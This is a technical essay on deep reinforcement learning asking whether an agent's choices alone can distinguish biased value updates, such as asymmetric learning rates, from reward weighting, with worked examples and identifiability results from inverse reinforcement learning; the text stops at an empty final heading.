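# Telling optimistic or pessimistic value updates apart from reward weighting in deep reinforcement learning agents, using only their choices

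## What the observer sees and what may lie behind it

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the designer assigns to each step. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces the reward estimates that the agent uses to choose its actions. Some trained agents tend to choose risky options, others familiar or untried ones. This may be because the reward favours those options, or because the learning rule has made the agent's estimates too high or too low.

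An agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons. One gives 1 point every time. The other is a gamble that adds 3 points or subtracts 1 with equal probability, so it also gives 1 point on average. The agent chooses the gamble 73% of the time. Perhaps its reward function multiplies gains by 1.2 and leaves losses unchanged. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 3.6 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, and the sure point is worth 1.2. Or perhaps its reward equals the points, but its learning rule takes larger steps after better-than-expected outcomes than after worse-than-expected ones, in the ratio 21 to 19. Its estimate for the gamble then settles around 1.1, where the upward and downward steps cancel on average, while its estimate for the sure point settles at 1. In both cases the agent values the gamble 0.1 more than the sure point, and an observer who counts button presses sees the same 73%.

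Psychologists have faced the same problem of telling reward weighting apart from optimistic or pessimistic updates when studying people. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes an experiment in which Niv and colleagues had participants learn about stimuli with equal average payoffs but different spreads. Niv's group compared a standard learning model, a model with a curved utility for money (reward weighting), and a model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises (optimistic or pessimistic updates). The model with separate learning rates fitted the choices best, though this is evidence about people and compares only three models.

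### Values, updates and choices

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Later rewards count for less because a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The action value, or Q-value, is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s.

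Q-learning is a standard way to learn these values. After each step the agent computes a prediction error, the difference between the value that the update aims at and the current estimate:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The maximum runs over the actions available in s′. The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1.

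Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a corridor of three squares with an exit at the bottom that gives a reward of 1. All estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 1. After the first run to the exit, only the move out of the last square has a nonzero estimate, which is 1. On the second run the estimate for the square before it becomes 0.9, and on the third run the estimate for the top square becomes 0.81. Each update uses the agent's own estimate for the next square, so value spreads backwards one step at a time, and an error in an estimate spreads the same way.

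When the agent keeps its estimates in a table, with one cell for each state-action pair, the errors eventually go away. Murphy notes that tabular Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values if the agent visits every pair infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks in the right way. This guarantee is for the standard update and doesn't cover a rule that treats good and bad surprises differently.

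A policy is the rule that turns values into choices. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest value. An epsilon-greedy policy picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the highest-valued one. A softmax policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how strongly the agent favours the highest-valued action.

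These rules differ in how much an agent's choices reveal about its values. With two buttons and ε at 0.1, an epsilon-greedy agent presses the button it values more 95% of the time, however large the gap between the two values, so its choices reveal only the ranking. A softmax agent's choices reveal more, because the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the gap between the two values divided by the temperature τ. A gap of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.1 give the 73% in the opening case, but so would a gap of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.2. An observer who doesn't know τ therefore learns the gap only up to scale. Under any choice rule of this kind, an agent that overestimates every value by 50 chooses exactly as an accurate one does, so its choices don't reveal the level of its values.

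### What a deep network changes

A table of values is impractical for a video game because the agent may never see the same screen twice. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs one value for each action. The DQN studied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) had about 1.5 million adjustable parameters. All states share these parameters, so an update after one screen also changes the estimates for others, including screens the agent has never seen.

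Sharing parameters across states causes errors even when rewards aren't random. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this first with polynomials instead of networks. They gave ten actions identical true values and sampled those values without noise at a handful of states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. They then fitted a polynomial to each action's samples. The ten curves disagreed, even though the true values were the same. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample but was less accurate between them. The estimates therefore depended on which states were sampled.

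The same team then trained DQN on deterministic Atari games. In the six games whose learning curves they plotted, its value estimates ended up consistently higher than the discounted reward the trained agents went on to collect. Such errors are uneven. They raise the estimated values of some actions above others, which a uniform error would not do, and an observer who sees only the agent's choices can mistake the result for a preference.

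### Two places where a preference can sit

Reward weighting is how much each kind of outcome counts in the reward used to train the agent. For example, gains might count 1.2 times as much as losses. An optimistic update is a learning rule whose estimates are systematically higher than the true expected return under the agent's own reward, and a pessimistic update is one whose estimates are systematically lower.

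An agent is optimistic if it values an option above what the option is worth under the agent's own reward. The agent that counts gains at 1.2 values the gamble at 1.3, which is correct under its reward, so it is not optimistic. The agent with lopsided learning rates is optimistic because it values the gamble at 1.1 when the gamble is worth 1 under its reward. An equivalent reward is a changed reward under which an undistorted agent would make the same choices as the distorted one. In the opening case, counting gains at 1.2 is an equivalent reward for the lopsided learner.

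Mahajan and Seymour draw the line elsewhere. They borrow a similar contrast from computational psychiatry, between "solving the wrong problem" and "solving the right problem wrongly", but they treat unequal learning rates as changes to the objective, which puts them on the "wrong problem" side. They also put a pessimistic form of Q-learning there, one that replaces the maximum in the update with a blend of the values of the best and worst next actions. This is defensible, since a designer may choose such a rule on purpose to make an agent cautious. But it blurs the question here, which is whether the optimistic or pessimistic leaning would remain if an accurate learner were given the same reward.

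Five mechanisms can distort the estimates while leaving the reward alone:

- Unequal learning rates let good surprises move an estimate further than bad ones, or the reverse.
- Taking the maximum over noisy estimates tends to pick out the ones that are too high, which is called maximisation bias.
- Corrections for that bias, such as training several value networks (critics) and using the lowest of their estimates, can overshoot and leave values too low.
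- Optimistic starting values make untried actions look good until experience brings them down.
- Offline pessimism, common when an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try things for itself, marks down actions that the dataset hardly contains.

### Four observers and what each could identify

Whether choices can separate these causes depends on which choices the observer sees and under what conditions. In all four cases below, the observer sees the payments but not the reward that the agent's training computes from them.

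Something is identifiable if unlimited data of the stated kind would determine it uniquely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of data as a function f that takes a reward R and returns what the observer would see. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. Here the unknown is a pair, a reward together with a learning rule, and the pair is identifiable only if no other pair yields the same data.

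That is more than the question needs. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm when every candidate that fits the data gives the same answer to the question. For example, the observer doesn't need to know the scale of the reward, as long as the leaning has the same source in all the remaining candidates, whether that is the value updates or the reward weighting.

**The policy observer** watches an agent that has stopped learning. With enough time, this observer learns the probability of every action in every state the agent reaches, and nothing else. The reward and learning rule are identifiable if only that pair could have produced the policy. This is unlikely, because Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even an undistorted softmax-type policy is compatible with a family of rewards.

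A narrow class of rewards may not contain an equivalent reward, though. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that, for some settings of optimism, a softmax-rational model could not fit simulated demonstrators' choices well under any of the rewards tried. If the observer has good reason to restrict the possible rewards, such a poor fit is a clue that the learner is distorted.

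**The history observer** has a record of the states, choices and outcomes in order, starting from the first trial. For this observer, a pair is identifiable if no other pair gives the same probabilities to every possible course of learning. The two button-pressers from the opening case both end at 73%, but they may get there by different paths.

Existing methods use such paths to infer the reward, but they assume the update rule, which is in dispute here. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, recover a reward from the sequence of policies that an agent passes through, assuming that each update follows the gradient, the direction in which the agent's expected reward rises fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only states and actions but assumes a particular update rule and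 a known, small learning rate. Both show that a history can reveal the reward once the rule is known, which is a weaker result than identifying the reward and the rule together.

Knowing the rule helps an observer infer the rewards, even when the rule is biased. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards of different sizes and a hole nearby. A rational agent avoids the hole whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about them from its choice. An optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the observer can tell which reward is larger.

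**The environment tester** can also change payments, odds or the way actions lead from state to state, and let the agent learn under the new conditions. For this observer, identifiable means that no rival pair matches the behaviour in every available environment. Cao and colleagues showed that if the observer sees optimal softmax-type policies for one reward under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, the reward is determined up to an added constant. Their proof assumes that the agent solves both problems correctly, which a distorted learner doesn't do.

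If the gamble button is changed to pay 2 or 0, the agent that overweights gains values both buttons at 1.2 and presses each half the time. The lopsided learner values the gamble at 1.05 and the sure payment at 1, so at the same temperature it presses the gamble 62% of the time. This change distinguishes the two agents, but it doesn't rule out every reward. A reward that counts a payment of 2 as 2.1 and a payment of 3 as 3.2, and leaves the others at face value, reproduces both the earlier 73% and the 62%. The observer therefore needs more tests, such as offering the same payments at other odds. How soon the tests can tell lopsided learning from reward weighting depends on how unusual a reward the observer is willing to consider.

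**The retrainer** can do all this and can also change the training data and retrain the agent from scratch. An example is an auditor who may launch training runs but may not read the reward code. The auditor holds the hidden reward fixed and varies the amount of data and its coverage, meaning which actions appear in which states and how often. A pair is identifiable if no other pair predicts the choices of all the resulting agents. This is the strongest position of the four, because changing the coverage also changes the distortion, so an equivalent reward that fits one trained agent may not fit the next. Even accurate learners differ by chance from run to run when data are scarce, so the auditor needs many runs before a shift in the choices is informative. No published study seems to have made this comparison on deep agents using only their choices.

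Each observer in this order has all the information the previous one has, provided the history observer keeps watching after learning ends. A result of Skalse and colleagues then implies that the ambiguity cannot grow from one observer to the next.

### What hangs on the answer

An agent that gambles because of its initial value estimates may stop once it has tried everything often enough. An agent that avoids an action because it was rare in the dataset may take it after retraining on data with more examples of it. But if the behavior comes from how the agent weights rewards, more data only make it better at pursuing the weighted reward, and the weighting carries over to every new situation where the same reward applies.

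To predict how an agent will act in a new environment, an observer needs to know whether its choices reflect reward weighting or optimistic or pessimistic value updates. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made of economic models in the 1970s. He argued that decision rules fitted to past behaviour fail when circumstances change, because people adjust their decisions. A reward that merely reproduces an agent's choices in its current environment has the same weakness. If the observer mistakes an inflated estimate for a preference, the forecast for a new environment will include a leaning that the agent may no longer have.

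A wrong guess may do little damage when the distortion is small. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) considers an observer who misjudges how far-sighted a person is, and derives an upper bound on the expected error in the inferred reward that grows in proportion to the misjudgement. The bound applies to discounting, not optimism, and holds under the paper's conditions. Small errors are less reassuring for an engineer who has to fix the agent, because if the fault lies in the learning rule, rewriting the reward to cancel it works only until the next training run distorts the estimates differently.

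## Why the choices of a fixed policy cannot separate biased values from rewards

After an agent stops learning, an observer can always explain its choices with a one-line reward function that makes them optimal, no matter how distorted the agent's value estimates are.

### Building the equivalent reward

Take any table of action values Q, whatever learning rule produced it, and define a new reward:

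r′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, ·)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, weighted by how likely each is after action a in state s. Moving the last term to the other side gives

Q(s, a) = r′(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, ·)]

This is the Bellman optimality equation for the reward r′. It defines the correct value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. The equation has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1, as Rawat and Rust explain in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An undistorted agent with reward r′ therefore arrives at exactly the table Q. It has the same values as the distorted agent, so it makes the same choices, whether both choose greedily or by softmax.

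The argument also holds without a table, because a deep network that outputs a value for every action on every screen defines a Q, and the same subtraction gives its r′. For a video game, that r′ exists, though it might vary from screen to screen in ways no designer would write down.

The distortion can also sit in the update. Suppose the prediction error contains an extra term b(s, a):

δ = r + b(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

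An agent that adds a bias term b to its value update computes the same update at every step as a standard agent with the reward r + b. If b never changes, an observer can't tell the two agents apart even from their complete learning histories, because they differ only in where the code adds b.

Any distortion whose estimates converge fits this form. Its b(s, a), which equals r′ − r, is the amount by which the final estimate exceeds the average update target. In most real mechanisms, however, b changes with the odds, the amount of data or the noise in the payments, so an observer who can vary these can look for the resulting changes.

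### An example with two states

In state A, an agent can either work, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in A, or try to cross to state B, which gives no reward and succeeds one time in ten. If the attempt fails, the agent stays in A. In B, it chooses between rewards of 9 and 8, and either choice ends the run. The discount factor is 0.5. An accurate learner values working at 2 and crossing at 1.35, so it chooses to work.

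Now suppose the agent takes steps nine times as large after good surprises as after bad ones. With small steps and enough trials of every action, its estimate for crossing settles at 3 and its estimate for working at 2.5, so it prefers to cross. A successful crossing leads to a state worth 9, or 4.5 after discounting, which is 1.5 above the estimate of 3. A failure leaves the agent in a state worth 3, or 1.5 after discounting, which is 1.5 below it. Failures are nine times as common, but each success moves the estimate nine times as far, so the steps cancel out on average.

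The formula gives the equivalent reward for crossing as 3 − 0.5 × (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3) = 1.2. The other three rewards stay the same because the outcomes of those actions aren't random, so the lopsided steps don't distort them.

| State and action | Actual reward | Distorted estimate | Equivalent reward r′ | Another equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, work | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A, cross | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
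| B, large prize | 9 | 9 | 9 | 33 |
| B, small prize | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

So an accurate agent that received 1.2 for every attempt to cross, successful or not, would make the same choices as the lopsided learner. The same is true of an accurate agent for which the prizes counted as 33 and 32.

### Distortions that leave no trace

The last column comes from adding 24 to both estimates in B and applying the formula again. Both estimates rise by the same amount, so the choice between the prizes doesn't change, and the estimates in A stay the same. In general, adding any amount c(s) to the estimates of all actions in a state changes no choices. The equivalent reward changes by c(s) − γ · E[c(s′)]. This pattern is known as potential-based shaping, and it also links rewards to starting values.

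If the agent's estimates in B become 24 too high only after it has finished learning, nobody can detect this from its choices. But if the updates add 24 to both prizes during learning, the inflated values spread back to A and make crossing look better. An otherwise accurate learner with this fault behaves like an accurate learner given the rewards in the last column, so it crosses when it should work.

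Cao and colleagues proved a matching result for agents that choose by softmax and receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and assign any number v(s) to each state. Exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with those numbers as the values of the states:

f(s, a) = λ · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and λ is the size of the bonus, which acts as the temperature. The observed choices determine the first term but do not constrain v. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k numbers, but the choice probabilities supply only n × (k − 1) because they must add up to one in each state. This leaves n numbers free. In the two-state example, the reward has four numbers and the policy supplies two.

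The theorem doesn't depend on how the policy came about, so it also applies to policies that a distorted learner produced. Setting every v(s) to zero gives the reward λ · log π(a|s), which is higher for actions the agent takes more often. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits any behaviour perfectly, but the observer can't use it to predict what the agent would do elsewhere.

### Planner and reward

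*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the same ambiguity in people, and its framework fits any agent. It defines a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair of a planner and a reward explains a policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward. In the two-state example, lopsided learning with the actual payments is one such pair, and accurate learning with r′ is another.

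There are many more. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, since a planner is free to ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate pairs that fit every policy:

- a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that looks only at the immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else;
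- an anti-greedy planner that always picks the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of the reward in the greedy pair.

Under the anti-greedy pair, the agent in the example loses a point whenever it crosses and always picks the action that loses the most points.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair that explains a policy can be run to produce that policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But given a program for the policy, each of the three degenerate pairs needs only a few more lines, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds very little, so preferring simplicity can't even distinguish a reward from its opposite.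 These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. In a contrived language, any chosen pair could be the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is probably far from the simplest, because human biases are complicated. For example, just having seen an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such details.

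This part of the argument is weaker for artificial agents. A few hundred lines of training code and a short reward rule may well be the shortest description of what a trained network does. The true pair would then be among the simplest, but the degenerate pairs would be too, so simplicity alone wouldn't be enough to identify the true one.

### When the training code is known

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't come from behaviour alone. These assumptions are hard to justify for people but may be easy to get for an artificial agent, because a person who can read its training code can check whether good and bad surprises have the same learning rate, or whether the update takes a maximum over noisy estimates. Reading the code also rules out the degenerate pairs of planner and reward, since ordinary training code doesn't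 ignore the reward or minimise it.

This is a good reply, but it relies on evidence other than the agent's choices, so it doesn't help an observer who has only those. The code also doesn't show how large a distortion will be. Nothing in DQN's code adds an amount to the value estimates, yet van Hasselt and colleagues found that the estimates were too high in their Atari experiments.

An observer with the agent's learning code can run it on many candidate rewards and keep those that lead to the observed policy. This accounts for the distortion without requiring a theory of it. But several rewards may remain, because a biased learner, like an accurate one, can turn different rewards into the same policy. An observer without the code may try to learn the planner from data, but this again requires assumptions about which planners are likely.

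### A reward that fits in only one environment

The formula for r′ averages over next states, so it depends on the transition probabilities. If those probabilities change and the distorted agent retrains, its equivalent reward usually changes too.

Suppose someone blocks the path between A and B, so that every attempt to cross fails. Nothing in A is random any more, so the distortion disappears when the lopsided learner retrains. It then values working at 2 and crossing at 1, so it works. But an accurate agent with the reward r′ still gets 1.2 for each attempt to cross and only 1 for working, so it keeps trying to cross. An observer who fitted r′ before the path closed would wrongly predict that the lopsided learner does the same.

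Counting the prizes as 33 and 32 gives the right prediction here, because a failed attempt earns zero reward. The prediction is wrong if the chance of crossing drops to 5% instead. The lopsided learner still crosses, because it estimates 2.19 for crossing and 2.09 for working. The accurate agent with the larger prizes works, because it values working at 2 and crossing at about 1.78.

Changing the environment doesn't always expose the difference. Suppose the agent is greedy and the observer can vary only the chance of crossing. An accurate agent for which the large prize counts as 49 then switches from working to crossing at 2 in 47, or about 4.3%, the same point at which the lopsided learner switches. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to change something else as well.

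Fitted rewards can also fail in new environments when the demonstrator has no bias. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. One method inferred a reward that partly encoded the robot's original way of moving, and training on that reward failed completely when two of the legs were disabled. Another method learned a separate term of the form γ · h(s′) − h(s) to capture the part of the reward that depends on the environment. Trained on the remaining reward, the robot learned to crawl. This second method is proven to recover the true reward only when the environment has no randomness and the reward depends only on the state.

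### What more environments can settle

An observer learns something when a reward fitted in one environment fails in another. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much an observer could learn by choosing the environments. They noted that adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes what is optimal in any environment. They called this representational unidentifiability and considered it harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. They called the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, which arises because a single environment doesn't offer enough tests.

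In their setting, the agent acts optimally and its reward depends only on the state. Each observed policy gives linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy, so each new environment rules out some candidate rewards. If the observer can set any transition probabilities, a small number of experiments, growing only logarithmically, determines the reward up to scale and an added constant. A constant reward always remains possible, because every policy is optimal under it.

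A distorted learner violates the assumption of optimality. There may be no non-constant reward under which its policies in different environments are all optimal, and an observer who had assumed the agent was accurate would then know that something is wrong.

Cao and colleagues' result for two sufficiently different environments also leaves open the possibility that no reward explains both policies. For example, with two states and two actions, two policies supply four numbers, while a reward has only three once the constant is set aside. Usually, therefore, no single reward will explain both of a distorted learner's policies.

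Finding a reward that fits both policies doesn't show that the agent is unbiased. A bias term that stays the same in both environments acts as a reward bonus in both, so no test of this kind can detect it. If no reward fits, the cause may be an error in the data rather than a biased agent. Cao and colleagues point out that unless their equations are well conditioned, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

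### Restricting the reward

Economists often can't run experiments, so they restrict the reward instead. One of the two common restrictions Rawat and Rust describe is to assume that the reward has a known form with only a few unknown parameters, such as a weight for each of several known components.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent chooses by softmax, and the observer knows that its reward is a positive weight times wages plus a positive weight times prizes. Even without knowing the temperature, the observer can infer the ratio of the value gap in A to the value gap in B from the agent's choices. For the lopsided learner, the gaps are 0.5 in A and 1 in B, so the ratio is 0.5. For an accurate agent that prefers to cross, the ratio is 0.41 − (weight on wages / weight on prizes), which is below 0.41. No positive weights can therefore reproduce the lopsided learner's choices at any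 temperature. The observer can conclude that either the agent is distorted or its reward contains something else, such as a bonus for trying to cross.

This conclusion depends on knowing the discount factor. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.5, an accurate agent that gave wages about 1% of the weight of prizes would produce a ratio of exactly 0.5. An observer who isn't sure of the discount factor could therefore mistake the lopsided learner for a patient agent that hardly values wages.

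The other restriction, called an anchor, is to assume that the reward of one action in each state is known. This supplies the n numbers that the policy leaves free, so only one reward function fits the choices. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives a reward function that fits the choices perfectly but still leads to wrong predictions.

When the learner is distorted, an observer can infer wrong rewards even from correct anchors. Suppose the observer knows the temperature and knows that the reward is 1 for working and 8 for the small prize. The calculation then gives 9 for the large prize, which is correct, and 1.2 for crossing, whose true reward is 0. This solution is unique and fits every choice, but its reward for crossing is wrong because the method assumes an accurate planner.

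### Preferences, beliefs and small errors in the planner

The lopsided learner's estimates also exactly match those of an agent that calculates values accurately but believes a crossing succeeds half the time. An observer could therefore mistake the distortion for a false belief about the environment, as well as for a preference.

Rawat and Rust treat an agent's reward, its beliefs about transitions and its discount factor as three unknowns to be inferred together. Choices alone don't determine all three. Economists usually address this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. An agent with optimistic or pessimistic value updates behaves as if its beliefs didn't match them, even though it holds no explicit beliefs about probabilities.

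Researchers who know the reward can instead infer beliefs from choices. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues assumed that a tennis server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how players think the direction of a serve affects their chances. Someone who knew a trained agent's reward could look for optimism in a similar way, but an observer who has only the choices can't.

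An observer whose model of the planner is nearly right may still infer a badly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured errors on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. They proved that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same is true if the observer's transition probabilities are slightly wrong, which is the kind of mistake an observer makes by treating a learner with optimistic or pessimistic value updates as accurate. A wrong temperature adds no error on this scale.

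Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed policy, which arise in practice because an observer has to estimate choice probabilities from a limited number of choices. Under the standard softmax-type models, a small error in these estimates can lead to a very different inferred reward, because very different rewards can produce almost identical policies.

These results seem to conflict with the proportional error bound in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Skalse and Abate object that that paper compares rewards number by number. Two rewards can be very close on that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. The paper also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false.

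Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case, since one bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. An observer might do much better with typical rewards, or after excluding the problematic ones in advance. But Skalse and Abate add that exclusion helps only if the true reward is among those left, and a distorted learner's choices may fit one of the wrong ones perfectly.

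## Different learning rates for good and bad surprises

The lopsided learner in the earlier examples follows a rule that Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002. As Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the agent computes the prediction error δ as usual, but then rescales it according to its sign:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (1 − κ) · δ if δ is positive

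Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (1 + κ) · δ if δ is negative

Here κ is a fixed number between −1 and 1. When κ = 0, the rule is ordinary Q-learning. A positive κ gives bad surprises more weight and makes the agent cautious, and a negative κ makes it seek risk. Engineers use the rule deliberately, for example in the trading agent in *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019). According to *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), one reason to rescale the prediction error instead of the reward is that learning from transformed rewards can converge poorly.

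The examples below use κ = −1/2, which multiplies good surprises by 1.5 and bad ones by 0.5, a ratio of 3 to 1.

### Where the estimate settles

Take a single button that pays a random amount X, with no later states. The prediction error is X minus the current estimate v. With a small learning rate, the estimate settles where the upward and downward steps cancel on average, as in the earlier examples:

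3 · E[(X − v)⁺] = E[(v − X)⁺]

The superscript plus means that negative numbers count as zero. As v rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so there is only one solution. The solution would be the mean of X if the learning rates were equal, but with unequal rates it is an expectile, a statistic that Newey and Powell introduced in econometrics in 1987. An expectile is also the guess of X that minimises the expected squared error when errors are weighted by their direction. In this case, an error counts three times as heavily when X turns out higher than the guess.

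Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025) proved in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* that the estimate converges to the expectile with probability 1, assuming that the payments are independent draws from one bounded distribution and that the learning rate shrinks over time. The rates must add up to infinity, so that the agent can escape a bad starting value, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies out.

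If the button always gives the same reward c, an estimate below c produces only good surprises and an estimate above c only bad ones. In both cases the estimate moves towards c. Unequal learning rates change how fast it gets there, but it still ends at the correct value.

### A gamble against a sure payment

Suppose the button pays +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The balance condition becomes 3p(1 − v) = (1 − p)(v + 1), which gives

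v = (4p − 1) / (1 + 2p)

At p = 0.5 the agent values the gamble at 0.5, although it is worth 0 on average. The gamble would be worth 0.5 on average if the odds of winning were 3 to 1 instead of even. At every p, the agent values the gamble as if the odds of the better prize were three times what they are.

If the alternative is a sure 0.2, the agent gambles whenever the chance of winning, p, is above 1/3, because that is where its estimate for the gamble passes 0.2. An accurate agent without reward weighting compares 2p − 1 with 0.2, so it gambles only when p is above 0.6.

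An accurate agent that weights gains five times as much as losses also switches at p = 1/3, because it values the gamble at 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1 and the sure payment at 5 × 0.2 = 1. If the sure payment is 0 instead, the switch points differ slightly, at 0.25 for the agent with unequal learning rates and 0.167 for the agent that overweights gains.

The two agents' switching points differ widely if every payment rises by 1, so that the gamble pays 2 or 0 and the sure payment is 1.2. The lopsided learner still switches at 1/3, because all its estimates rise by 1 and the surprises stay the same. The other agent switches at 0.6, because every payment is now a gain or zero, and multiplying them all by five doesn't change how they compare.

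### Allowing any utility curve

An observer may suspect a subtler reward than one that multiplies gains by five. Let the reward be any increasing function u of the payment, which economists call a utility curve. An accurate agent with this reward is indifferent between the gamble and a sure amount c when

p · u(1) + (1 − p) · u(−1) = u(c)

The units of utility are arbitrary, so set u(−1) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The agent then switches at p = u(c). The lopsided learner switches where its estimate equals c, which is at p = (1 + c)/(4 − 2c). So the curve

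u(c) = (1 + c) / (4 − 2c)

reproduces its choice in every comparison between a gamble with these two prizes and a sure amount between them. The curve rises from 0 to 1 and gets steeper on the way, as one would expect of a taste for risk. An observer who varies only the odds and the sure amount can't rule it out if the agent is greedy.

A softmax agent's choices reveal a little more. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the lopsided learner's estimate for the gamble rises by 1.5, and from 0.5 to 1 it rises by only 0.5. An accurate agent's expected utility rises equally in both halves, whatever its utility curve. When the alternative is a fixed sure amount, the log odds of gambling therefore rise three times as much in the first half as in the second for the lopsided learner, and linearly with p for the accurate agent. This difference is only informative if the agent chooses exactly by softmax at a constant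 temperature.

Changing the stakes exposes a greedy agent too. Bellini and colleagues list two properties of expectiles that matter here. If every payment rises by some amount, the expectile rises by that amount, and if every payment doubles, the expectile doubles. The lopsided learner therefore keeps its switching point of 1/3 however the observer shifts or scales the stakes. To match it everywhere, an accurate agent would need a utility curve whose certainty equivalents follow both changes. (The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds equally good.)

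Only a straight-line utility curve makes certainty equivalents follow shifts and also double when the stakes double. If they follow shifts, u(x + m) must rank all gambles in the same order as u(x) for every shift m. Two utility curves rank all gambles alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so the slope of u must change by the same factor over every step of length m. Among smooth curves, only straight lines and exponentials have this property. An exponential curve bends by a fixed amount per point, so it treats a gamble for 2 points differently from one for 1 point, and certainty equivalents don't double with the stakes. But an agent with a straight-line utility curve switches at 0.6.

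Each agent gambles when the chance of winning is above the value in the table. The exponential agent's utility is e^(1.14x), with 1.14 chosen to fit the first row.

| Gamble and sure payment | Lopsided learner | Gains count five times | Exponential utility | Accurate, no weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, against 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| +1 or −1, against 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
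| All raised by 1: 2 or 0, against 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| All doubled: +2 or −2, against 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

An observer needs both changes. Raising the payments doesn't expose the exponential agent, and doubling them doesn't expose the one that overweights gains.

This argument assumes that the reward attaches a fixed number to each payment, so it can't exclude a preference that depends on how a payment compares with what the agent expected. In 1991 the economist Faruk Gul proposed a theory of such preferences, in which people judge each outcome of a gamble against the value they put on the gamble itself. Bellini and colleagues show that the values in Gul's theory are exactly expectiles of utility. A person who enjoys pleasant surprises three times as much as they dislike unpleasant ones would make the same choices as the lopsided learner at any stakes. Designers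 can also make an expectile the goal of training, as *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) does with a method that adjusts the policy directly. So the observer has to assume that the reward depends only on the payments, which is reasonable for most reward code.

### An agent that has both

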